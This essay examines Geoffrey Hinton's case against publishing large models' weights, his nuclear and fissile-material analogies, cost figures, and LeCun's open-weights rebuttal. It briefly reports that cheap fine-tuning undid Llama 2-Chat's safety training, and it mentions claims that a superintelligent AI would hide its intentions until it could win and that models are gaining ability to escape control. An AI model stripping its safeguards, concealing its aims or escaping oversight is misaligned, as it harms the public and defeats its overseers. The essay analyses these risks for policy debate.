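# Geoffrey Hinton's case against releasing the weights of large AI models

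## What Hinton has said about open weights, and what changed

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who has worked on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, since he began graduate study in Edinburgh in 1972. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. He worked half time at Google for ten years, and since leaving in 2023 he has argued that companies should stop releasing the weights of their largest AI models. He has likened this to selling nuclear weapons in a shop and, later, to making the material for them available to everyone.

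Hinton built his reputation on openly published research, so his opposition to releasing model weights looks at first like a reversal. Whether it is one depends on what a laboratory releases.

### Papers, code and weights

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has billions of weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on its training data. Each step replaces a weight $w$ with $w - \eta g$, where $g$ (the gradient) measures how fast the error rises as $w$ rises, and $\eta$ is a small step size. After enough steps, the weights together determine what the model can do.

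Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton explained that people write a program that tells the network how to learn, and the network then extracts its structure from the data. As a result, he said in the summer of 2025 on One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, people's control over a neural network is more like their control over a child, whereas a programmer can change the behaviour of ordinary software by changing a few lines.

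When a laboratory publishes a paper, readers with enough data, computers and skill can repeat the work. If it also publishes the code, they don't have to write it themselves, but they still have to pay for the training. Publishing the weights gives them the trained model. In early 2023 Meta published the code for its language model LLaMA but offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. The weights leaked in March. Tech Monitor, a British technology site, mistakenly reported that the source code had leaked, a common error at the time.

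An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. "Open source" is an older term that strictly covers software whose source code is public and reusable. Hinton often uses it loosely to mean open weights, as does Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and Hinton's best-known opponent on the question. They argue mostly about foundation models, which are large, general models that are expensive to train and that other people use to make more specialised ones.

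Those people usually work by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of data. It uses the same update rule as the original training, at a small fraction of the cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken the ones the developer has trained into the weights. Other safeguards, such as filters on users' requests, are part of the service that runs the model, so they don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own machine.

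### An open record, with patents

Hinton's methods reached industry through papers and students. He gave speech recognition as an example in an oral history recorded for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024. In 2009 his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed showed that neural networks did slightly better than the existing technology at acoustic modelling, the front end of a speech recogniser. By 2012 Google had turned the idea into a product on Android phones. That year two other students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with Hinton's help to build the image-recognition network now called AlexNet. "The dam broke", as Hinton put it, and large numbers of researchers switched to neural networks. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

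The AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), described the network's design in detail, and its three authors publicly released their code for training it on graphics cards. They reported that training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. A competent group elsewhere could have trained its own weights at modest expense, so withholding AlexNet's would have protected very little.

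Hinton published his research freely, but he also owned and sold the rights to it, as academics in applied fields often do. Soon after the paper came out, the Chinese company Baidu offered money, and the three researchers founded a company so that they would have something to sell. It owned six patent applications, Hinton recalled on the podcast episode Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025), though "mainly we were selling ourselves". He ran an auction by email in which each bid had to raise the last by a million dollars, and an hour without a new bid would end it. Microsoft and DeepMind dropped out. Hinton and his partners stopped the bidding at $44 million, while Baidu was still in, because they wanted to work at Google.

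Hinton is not known to have endorsed releasing the weights of a large model, so the charge that he reversed his position has little support. He was earlier open with ideas and code, when weights were comparatively cheap to produce, and he later objected to releasing weights that cost a fortune to produce. He seems to have made a new distinction between open science and open weights, which nobody had much reason to make in 2012. His first remarks on the subject, though, did not make that distinction clearly.

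### The statements, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, weeks after leaving Google, Hinton discussed open source with Tech Monitor following a lecture at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The danger of open source, he said, "is that it enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. Open-sourcing everything would be "a very quick way to discover how [AI] can go wrong". He thought a dangerous technology might be safer in the hands of a few large firms, "preferably in several different countries", which would look for ways to control it while they built it. Hinton did not mention weights or fine-tuning. Taken literally, his remark about a few firms is about who should develop the technology, not just who should have the weights, and it is the hardest of his statements to reconcile with the research culture he came from.

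Later in 2023 he argued the matter with LeCun on the social network X. The best-known version of his argument came on 9 February 2024, at a conference of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. "Open-sourcing big models is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio ..." he said, referring to a chain of electronics shops. He went on, "Bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things." *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reported that he also urged regulators to concentrate on closing off the source code of large language models, which the headline over the article described as a call to ban open-source models. "Source code" is again a loose term here, since a bad actor needs a model's weights to fine-tune it. Hinton offered the restriction as an alternative to slowing AI down, which he thought economic incentives had made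 impossible. For that reason he had not signed the previous year's open letter asking for a six-month pause.

By August 2024, Hinton was talking specifically about weights. In a keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he said of companies that open-source large language models, "I just think that's crazy," because "cyber criminals grab those weights and fine-tune it". Buntz (2024) noted in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* that training such a model can cost more than $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could spend on research, and that people had downloaded Meta's models hundreds of millions of times.

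Hinton also warned of biological harm in the Nobel interview of 6 December 2024. He said AI could make it relatively easy to design viruses like the one behind Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos", and added, "It gets much easier if you release the weights of a large model." He said people take the model and fine-tune it, and he again called the companies' practice of releasing weights "crazy".

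Hinton's comparison to fissile material appears to date from January 2025. It shifted the analogy from the nuclear bomb itself to the enriched uranium or plutonium it needs, which is the hardest part to obtain. The remark circulated without the name of the interview it came from. It probably comes from Hinton's conversation with the podcaster Curt Jaimungal, published on 18 January 2025 as Theories of Everything's *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation*, in which he compared open-sourcing powerful models to giving everyone access to nuclear material. Some retellings date the fissile wording to 2023, when he began to speak out, but there is no good evidence for that date.

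Hinton's nuclear comparisons concern who gets hold of the most powerful models, not AI as a whole, and they are compatible with wanting those models to exist. On Tech Stuff in February 2025, he rejected the comparison journalists like to make between him and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the science of the atomic bomb. He said that atomic bombs are good only for destruction, while most uses of AI are very good, so people will keep developing it.

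Accounts of Hinton's views on open weights sometimes cite his April 2025 interview with CBS News. The written report, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, contains nothing about weights, though CBS News also posted a video of the full interview. In the report, Hinton compares humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, puts the risk of AI eventually taking control at 10% to 20%, and complains that the big companies are lobbying for less regulation.

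Hinton's objection became more specific over these two years. In 2023 he worried about open source in general and about unspecified craziness. By the end of 2024 he could name what was being released, the step by which someone would turn it to harm, and two of the harms. His confidence did not visibly change, and he produced no new evidence. His remarks come from talks and interviews and are a sentence or two each, and he doesn't say in any of them how large a model must be before releasing it becomes crazy.

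### Why he changed his mind about AI

Hinton's objection to open weights followed a larger change in his view of how soon machines would overtake people. For most of his career he expected this only in the distant future. Goodyear wrote in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* that he had once thought it would not happen in our lifetimes. At Cambridge in May 2023 he said he used to think such machines were 50 to 100 years away and now thought they were five to 20 years away. In December 2024 he gave even odds of AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, then remembered that this had been his guess a year earlier and changed the range to four to 19 years.

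Part of the reason was speed. Neural networks had begun to work at a rate "way beyond what anybody expected", he said on One Decision. The other part was an argument about digital machines, which the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* described as an unexpected advantage they may hold. Hinton set it out at Ai4 in 2024. Because a trained network is a set of numbers, engineers can make thousands of exact copies and show each one different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and the engineers then average those changes and apply the result to all of them. With $N$ copies the update becomes

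$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient from copy $k$. Every copy benefits from what each of the others has seen. People cannot do this, since no two brains have the same connections, and a teacher has to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. If people could, Hinton told the audience, everyone in the room might take a different course and all of them would end up knowing everything.

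The averaging works only because the weights can be copied exactly, which also makes released weights easy to spread. This same feature persuaded Hinton that digital intelligence might surpass human intelligence, but he has mostly presented the two worries separately. His warnings about open weights are about criminals and lone fanatics misusing a model that still does what they tell it, whereas he invokes copies that pool their learning when he is worried about AI taking over by itself.

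Hinton said in the Nobel interview that he "would like to have been concerned about this existential threat sooner", and on One Decision he named this delay as the bad decision of his career. He regrets his lack of foresight more than he feels guilty about the work. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that without him progress might have come a week or two later, "so I don't feel that guilty". Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and has issued similar warnings, does feel guilt, according to Fortune. On One Decision, Hinton also called the popular story of an honest scientist who had to quit Google to tell the truth "a myth". He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that his wish to speak freely determined only the exact timing.

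### The interviews of 2026

In 2026 Hinton talked mostly about subjects other than open weights. At Ai4 that August he warned that models were developing more complex intentions and a greater ability to escape control, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *“AI教父”拉响警报* (2026) ("AI godfather sounds the alarm"). In a remark relevant to misuse, he also said at the conference that although some people say defenders may have more resources than attackers, an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time.

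In an interview the Guardian published on 13 October, Hinton responded to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. On the same day, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter. The signatories want a global organisation to write rules for containing models with hacking abilities and keep a register of cases where a model gets out.

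In early November he warned, again in the Guardian, that AI might cause a Chernobyl-scale accident that year or the next. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reported the warning, and *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 快科技, summarised the scenario, in which hackers use AI either to attack critical infrastructure and cause a long, widespread power cut or to paralyse the world's financial system for a week. Hinton likened that summer's intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident that preceded Chernobyl. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) covered his interview with Channel 4 News later that month. It quoted him as seeing "a significant chance" that AI exterminates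 humanity, and described him as firmly in favour of slowing development down. In February 2024 he had thought slowing down was hopeless, and a year later he was still telling Tech Stuff that he was not asking anyone to do so.

Judging by the published accounts, Hinton did not mention open weights in any of these autumn interviews. This is a little odd, because the hackers in his Chernobyl scenario are the same people he had in mind at Ai4 in 2024, when he objected to giving them the weights. The remedies 快科技 listed were compulsory safety tests and independent evaluation for frontier models (the most capable at a given time), along with common standards across countries. Such rules could apply to open-weight models as easily as to closed ones, and a model that passed the tests could presumably still be released for anyone to download. Hinton has not withdrawn his objection to such releases,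 but his most specific known demand of regulators on the subject is still the one he made in Toronto in February 2024.

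## The argument behind the fissile material comparison

Unlike his slogan about buying nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, Hinton's fissile material comparison of January 2025 included a reason and a price. He also said that it was already "too late".

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Small states and groups lack nuclear bombs mainly because fissile material is hard to make. The design and the other parts are easier to come by.
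2. Dangerous AI has a matching bottleneck, the trained foundation model. Hinton puts the cost of training one at $100 million to $1 billion, more than criminals and terrorists can pay.
3. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them for harm at a small fraction of that cost.
4. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
5. A company that releases a large model's weights therefore removes the main constraint on bad actors, and removes it for good.

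The conclusion assumes that the price of a model is what holds bad actors back. If they mostly lack laboratory skill or access to targets, free weights help them only as far as the model can supply those things.

### Why fissile material is the hard part

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and weapons designers want about 90%. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by mass, and uranium-238 is only about 1% heavier. Plants usually spin uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235. Plutonium, the alternative, requires a reactor to produce it and a plant to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

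The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, sets thresholds in its *Safeguards Glossary* of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 8 kg of plutonium. Above either amount, it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. To turn $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of waste takes

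$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x},$$

where each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. With waste at 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units and 218 kg of natural uranium. The IAEA's 25 kg therefore works out at roughly 5,400 units and six tonnes of natural uranium.

By the same formula, a plant that recycles material from the later stages has done about three-quarters of the work of making bomb uranium by the time the uranium reaches 4%, an ordinary level for power station fuel. By 20%, it has done 92% of the work.

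History supports Hinton's first premise, at least for small groups. According to Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), the sites that produced uranium and plutonium took more than 80% of the money spent on the wartime American bomb project, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed and built the bombs, took about 4%. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature, and they produced a credible design in about three years. The premise is less complete for states. Many could enrich uranium but have chosen not to build bombs because of treaties, alliances or fear of the reaction.

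Nuclear controls depend on the material being scarce and countable. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let IAEA inspectors weigh and sample their material, check it against accounting records, seal containers and install cameras. Supplier countries also restrict exports of enrichment equipment. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, sharing a stage with Hinton in August 2026, said nuclear physics papers are generally open while governments control uranium tightly. She was arguing against treating AI as simply open or closed, but her distinction is close to the one Hinton draws between publishing research and publishing weights.

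### What training costs, and what fine-tuning costs

Even people who want more openness accept that frontier models are extremely expensive. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) called the resources they require "unlike anything modern industry has seen before" and worried that the expense would leave a few organisations in charge.

Companies rarely publish both the cost of training a model and the cost of fine-tuning it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the full training of V3 at 2.788 million hours of chip time, which it priced at $2 an hour. DeepSeek then trained the base version of V3 further to produce R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that this had taken about 147,000 hours at the same price. The ratio is

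$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2}{147{,}000 \times \$2} = \frac{\$5.576\text{ million}}{\$294{,}000} \approx 19.$$

R1 was an ambitious round of further training that gave the model new abilities. Removing a model's refusals can cost far less. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did it for under $200 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Meta had used 1.72 million chip-hours to train the underlying model. At DeepSeek's price per chip-hour, that would cost about $3.4 million, or about 17,000 times as much as removing the refusals.

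The nuclear comparison works better on this point than Hinton's short version of it suggests. In both cases, most of the effort goes into the general-purpose stage, and the later step towards a weapon takes relatively little. Fine-tuning is the easier final step, because someone with the weights can rent the chips they need, while someone with reactor fuel still needs centrifuges.

The DeepSeek figures also pose a problem for Hinton because $5.6 million is far below $100 million. The gap is smaller than it looks, since DeepSeek's total leaves out earlier research and experiments, and renting chips for one run is cheaper than building a laboratory with the expertise to plan it. Hinton also told One Decision that DeepSeek's models were probably the product of distillation, in which engineers train a smaller network to mimic the predictions of a larger one. If he is right, whoever trained the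 larger model covered part of the cost. But then some of a model's ability can be copied from its answers even when its owner keeps the weights private, which makes the bottleneck less restrictive than the one on uranium.

### Why one person might be enough

Hinton usually has cyberattacks and engineered viruses in mind when he talks about weights. He explained the danger of viruses at greatest length in June 2025, in the *Godfather of AI* episode of the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*. He said it would take only "one crazy guy with a grudge" who knows a little molecular biology and a lot about AI. A small cult might raise a few million dollars and design a whole set of viruses. Asked about governments, Hinton agreed that they could do it too, but thought they might be restrained by fear of retaliation and of the virus reaching their own people, fears that would not restrain someone who wants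 to destroy the world.

The cult's few million dollars would pay for DeepSeek's fine-tuning several times over but would not come near Hinton's price for a foundation model, so a group of that size gains the most from a release. It is less clear that money is what such groups lack. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011) studies a Japanese cult that had trained scientists and much more money than Hinton's imaginary one. The cult tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed, largely because it lacked practical skill, before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. A model that could coach people through the laboratory work would have helped Aum a great deal, but one that could only describe the work probably wouldn't have. Hinton said on the podcast that an attacker no longer needs to be a very skilled molecular biologist, but he cited no experiment to show it.

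His evidence on cyberattacks is also mixed. He told The Diary Of A CEO that attacks had grown about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because language models make it easier to trick people into giving up passwords or money (phishing). In his Nobel Prize interview he had given the same 1,200% figure for phishing alone. Closed chatbots can also write convincing phishing emails, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of releasing weights. He gave a better example in August 2026, when, according to Buntz, he described University of Toronto research on a cheap computer worm driven by a language model. An ordinary worm exploits the same flaw on every machine it reaches, but this one looks for a new flaw each time, so fixing one flaw doesn't stop it.

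Releasing a model's weights matters for cyberattacks because no company can close the account of an attacker who runs the model on their own machines. Hinton is worried enough about cyberattacks in general that he has split his family's savings among three Canadian banks, in case an attack brings one down.

### How weights differ from uranium

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but criminals wrote worms and states bred pathogens long before language models existed. A model can make such work easier, perhaps much easier, but it is not necessary. This is the most damaging difference for Hinton's argument, because it means that withholding weights can lower the risk of such attacks but cannot make them impossible.

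Attackers need more than model weights, and societies can control some of the other things they need. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could help people make biological weapons. It names much better screening of DNA orders as one measure that could reduce the danger, and argues that far more advanced biodefence would eliminate it. But it estimates that releasing such models under present conditions would cause many deaths in expectation, because those defences aren't in place. A second barrier such as DNA screening weakens the claim that weights are the main constraint, but only if it is already in place.

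Model weights are easy to copy, which makes a single release worse than a single sale of uranium and a ban harder to enforce. One upload can supply everyone with an internet connection indefinitely, whereas a kilogram of uranium can go to only one buyer and is used up in a bomb. A copy of the weights also has no mass for inspectors to check against records, gives off no radiation, and can be stolen without removing the original. Explaining on One Decision why he did not expect a disarmament treaty for AI, Hinton said that nobody could monitor other countries' AI work without access to all their servers, which they would not grant. Hidden copies of weights present the same problem.

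Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, reached a view like Hinton's from inside the open-source movement and saw no conflict with his support for free software. In Transformer's interview *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* (apparently from 2024), he compared open weights to a bomb given away free, with no sure way to defuse it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, went further in November 2026. He said that within a year open-weight models could pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, since users could remove the safeguards and make biological weapons, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

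Both men propose safeguards in the chips. Lessig wants kill switches on them for dangerous models, and Russell wants manufacturers to build in a security lock that nobody can remove. Chips are more like uranium than weights are, at least for an inspector, because they are physical objects from a small number of factories and a large model is useless without them. But an enormous number of chips are already in ordinary use, and none of them has Russell's lock.

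Several companies in more than one country can now train strong models, and not all of them want to keep the weights private. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) described the recent progress of Chinese open-weight models as "stunning". A US or Canadian rule would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Uranium suppliers have agreed on common export rules, and without a similar agreement on weights, Hinton's argument can only serve as advice to individual firms.

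The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If $C$ is the cost of a model today, $B$ is what a group can afford and $h$ is the halving time, the group has to wait

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{C}{B}$$

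before it can train an equivalent for itself. For a $100 million model, a $3 million budget and $h$ = 8 months, $t$ is about 40 months. For a $1 billion model it is about 67 months. The uncertainty is large, since the researchers' range for the halving time runs from five to 14 months. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, and a shortage of skilled people would lengthen it.

On these numbers, refusing to release a model provides a delay of a few years. Enrichment also became cheaper when centrifuges replaced the wartime methods, but that took decades. Hinton's fifth step is therefore too strong, because the constraint that a release removes was going to weaken anyway. A delay is still useful, though much less so if defenders don't use it to fix software and screen DNA orders.

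### What "too late" means

Objecting to new releases can still make sense even if, as Hinton said in January 2025, it was already too late. For models public by then, his remark follows from his fourth premise, because people have copies and nobody can get them back. Releasing the next model is a separate decision, and that model may be far more capable. Lessig thought the models of his day were unlikely to pose a significant risk and worried about later ones. Russell, speaking almost two years after Hinton's remark, said the serious danger was still up to a year away. If they are right, the releases that matter most had not yet happened when Hinton said it was too late.

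He may also have meant that the practice had become too common to stop. This would weaken his case more, though it would affect his proposed remedy and not his claim that releasing the weights is dangerous. A company can be wrong to publish a dangerous model even if its rivals will do the same, but holding back achieves less. The Chinese releases make this reading more plausible in 2026 than it was when he spoke.

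On either reading, Hinton's other views give him a reason to care about future releases. He told One Decision that the only hope was for the people with the most resources to build powerful, benevolent AIs that keep control of the malicious ones made by bad actors. He therefore assumes that bad actors will have some form of AI. His plan requires their AI to be weaker than the benevolent ones, but a company that releases the weights of a frontier model gives them one of the strongest models available.

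Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* proposes that people should press for restrictions in advance only where waiting for the first warning shock would be too late. The essay argues that a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win, but that criminals hacking people with open-weight models does not. This seems right for most cybercrime, which tends to come in many attacks of different sizes, so governments and software companies have something to react to, although attackers would already have the weights. This reasoning is much less reassuring for an engineered virus, because the first warning could be the pandemic itself.

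## The case for open weights made by LeCun and others

LeCun disagrees with almost every step of Hinton's argument, though they are friends. He is a French computer scientist who was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto after finishing his doctorate in Paris in 1987. He became known for his work on convolutional networks, the kind AlexNet later used, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he was the best-known defender of its decision to release the weights of its Llama models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that he left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years. He now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised $1.03 billion to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves.

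On 19 September 2023, LeCun testified to the US Senate's intelligence committee. According to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, he wanted researchers to be able to share ideas, papers, code "and trained models" quickly and freely. A trained model is a set of weights, so LeCun grouped weights with papers and code, whereas Hinton separates them. At a panel in Cannes the following February, covered in Wodecki's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (2024), LeCun accepted rules for AI products but opposed rules for research. Much of the dispute is over whether published weights count as research or as a product. LeCun treats them as research that scientists share, while Hinton thinks publishing them is more like selling a product that nobody can take off the market.

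### "It is not a bomb"

When a reporter asked LeCun about Hinton's nuclear comparison in 2024, he answered, "It is not a bomb; it is not meant to kill people," and said he did not understand the analogy at all, according to AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*. On a panel in Cannes, he had called the comparison "ridiculous" and said people should ask whether humanity would be better off with AI or without it, "not whether the technology is intrinsically dangerous". Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, argued more carefully on the same panel that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications.

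Hinton agrees about the difference. The atomic bomb "was really only good for one thing", he said on The Diary Of A CEO in June 2025, in the transcript that The Singju Post (2025) published, whereas AI is good for many. A month later he told One Decision that this was the biggest difference between the two. (Americans did once try using atomic bombs for fracking in Colorado, he added, and it "didn't work out too well".)

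Hinton can concede this and still object to releasing weights. The benefits he lists, in healthcare, education and industry, come from using a model, and a hospital can usually do that over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. LeCun's test of whether the world is better off with AI is therefore too broad for a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If people can already use the model as a service, the decision depends on how much good and how much harm publishing the weights would add.

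Hinton's later comparison to fissile material also weakens LeCun's objection, because governments control enriched uranium even though it fuels power stations. Rossi's distinction between a technology and its applications resembles the one between uranium and a warhead. LeCun's objection works better against the Radio Shack version, in which the shop sells something with no peaceful use.

But some benefits depend on having the weights. A company may be unwilling to send its data to an outside server, and a government may want a model it can adapt to its own language and that no foreign supplier can switch off. LeCun bases most of his case on examples like the government's.

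### Who controls the models

In a post on X in late 2023, LeCun told Hinton, Bengio and Russell that their "fear-mongering" helped corporate lobbyists and that the real catastrophe would be a few companies taking control of AI. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote, as The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported. He accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of seeking rules in their own favour under the guise of safety.

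Such rules could shut out rivals without naming them. A large company can pay for licences and compliance staff more easily than a university can. If a rule also required developers to monitor how people use their models, it would favour companies that sell access, because developers who had published their weights could not comply.

In a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, LeCun said that AI assistants are coming between people and nearly all the information they receive, and that no AI system is unbiased. He argued that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants, they will narrow the range of languages, values and political opinions that people meet. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that people need a varied press. Belshaw (2026) published the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. Vaughan-Nichols (2026),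 in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, concluded that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralised for most countries to rely on.

Releasing weights does not by itself solve this problem, since the company that trained a model can decide to keep the next one private. LeCun had tried to interest Meta's leaders in a more collective approach, which "didn't quite fly". After leaving, he and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit group that promotes open AI, started Project Tapestry. Its partners would train one global model together without handing over their data. Each trains a copy on its own material and shares only the resulting weights. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average,

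$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the set of weights from partner $k$, $n_k$ is the amount of data that partner used and $n$ is the total. The partners then start another round from $w$. This is a looser form of the pooling between copies that persuaded Hinton digital intelligence might overtake the human kind. LeCun wants to use it so that Kazakhstan or Vietnam, both represented at the project's first workshop in Paris that May, can have a share in a model they could not afford alone. A rule against circulating the weights of large models would end the project.

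His argument gained some support in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared that this might be the start of more regulation. Access returned within weeks, but customers abroad had learned that a government could cut them off from a closed model at short notice, which it cannot do to people who have already downloaded the weights.

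Hinton doesn't trust the companies either. On One Decision he called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "oligarchs" and asked his hosts whether they trusted such people to be in charge of AI. In a January 2026 interview carried by NetEase, he called both men "just irresponsible". His remedy is to regulate the companies. He told The Diary Of A CEO that firms will do whatever makes a profit and that regulation exists to stop them when this hurts society. But he said that relying on politicians to regulate companies is "not so good" if the companies own the politicians.

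That admission weakens Hinton's answer, and so does his 2023 remark that a dangerous technology might be safer with a few large firms. Regulation can limit what those firms do, but it can't easily give a small country its own model.

LeCun overreaches when he compares restrictions on AI to restrictions on printing. In Cannes he recalled that the Ottoman Empire had banned the printing press, and at the UN he called limits on access "akin to medieval obscurantism". The comparison works for a model that mainly tells people things, but less well for one that can carry out a task, such as breaking into a computer, because a person still has to do what a book describes.

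### Commercial interests

Most of the companies in this dispute stand to gain from the policy they recommend. While LeCun was at Meta, The Decoder suggested that the company might want to make Llama something like an operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android is for phones, and earn money from services built on it. The same article noted that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer and probably meant what he said. The chipmakers Nvidia and Samsung have invested in his new company, according to DoNews' *杨立昆* (LeCun's Chinese name), and Nvidia takes part in Project Tapestry with two other chipmakers, AMD and Intel.

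Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, openly linked free AI models to chip sales in July 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier at a much lower price, and had promised to publish its weights. Chip shares fell, partly because investors thought cheap models would need fewer chips. Huang disagreed, saying in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, "Free AI should be great for chips." He wanted American companies to be free to use the Chinese models, which he called excellent. He dismissed the fear that a downloaded model gives Beijing a back door, arguing that a company can run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its computer system.

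A sandbox protects the company that uses the model, but Hinton fears users who are themselves the attackers and have no reason to use one. Huang came closer to Hinton's concern when he urged Anthropic to lift its restrictions on Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and let everyone use it. He said that holding Mythos back achieved little because open models were available anyway. But he asked for Mythos "as a service", which Hinton's argument about weights does not rule out, because the weights would stay with Anthropic.

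Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, because a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese rivals of copying abilities from their models, and Axios listed both among the American laboratories lobbying Washington to shut those rivals out. But the lobbying is less uniform than LeCun's account suggests. OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open weights that same month, as did Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic did not sign but said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

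In November 2026, LeCun wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back weights after their release, which is true whatever Amodei's motives were.

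Hinton also has industry ties, since Google, which sells access to closed models, bought his company and employed him for ten years. But he left Google before his first known remarks on open weights, and he is hardly an ally of the closed laboratories. On Tech Stuff he attacked OpenAI for drifting from its safety mission towards profit. He said he would take it all back if Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave 30% of the company's computing power to safety research.

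### Whether more eyes make a model safer

Hinton's first known comparison of open-source AI to nuclear weapons came in an exchange with LeCun on X around the start of November 2023. LeCun had asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton replied, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, so it should all be OK. LeCun answered, "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities," and said he didn't see how the analogy was relevant. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reported the exchange, which may be why some people date the fissile material comparison to 2023.

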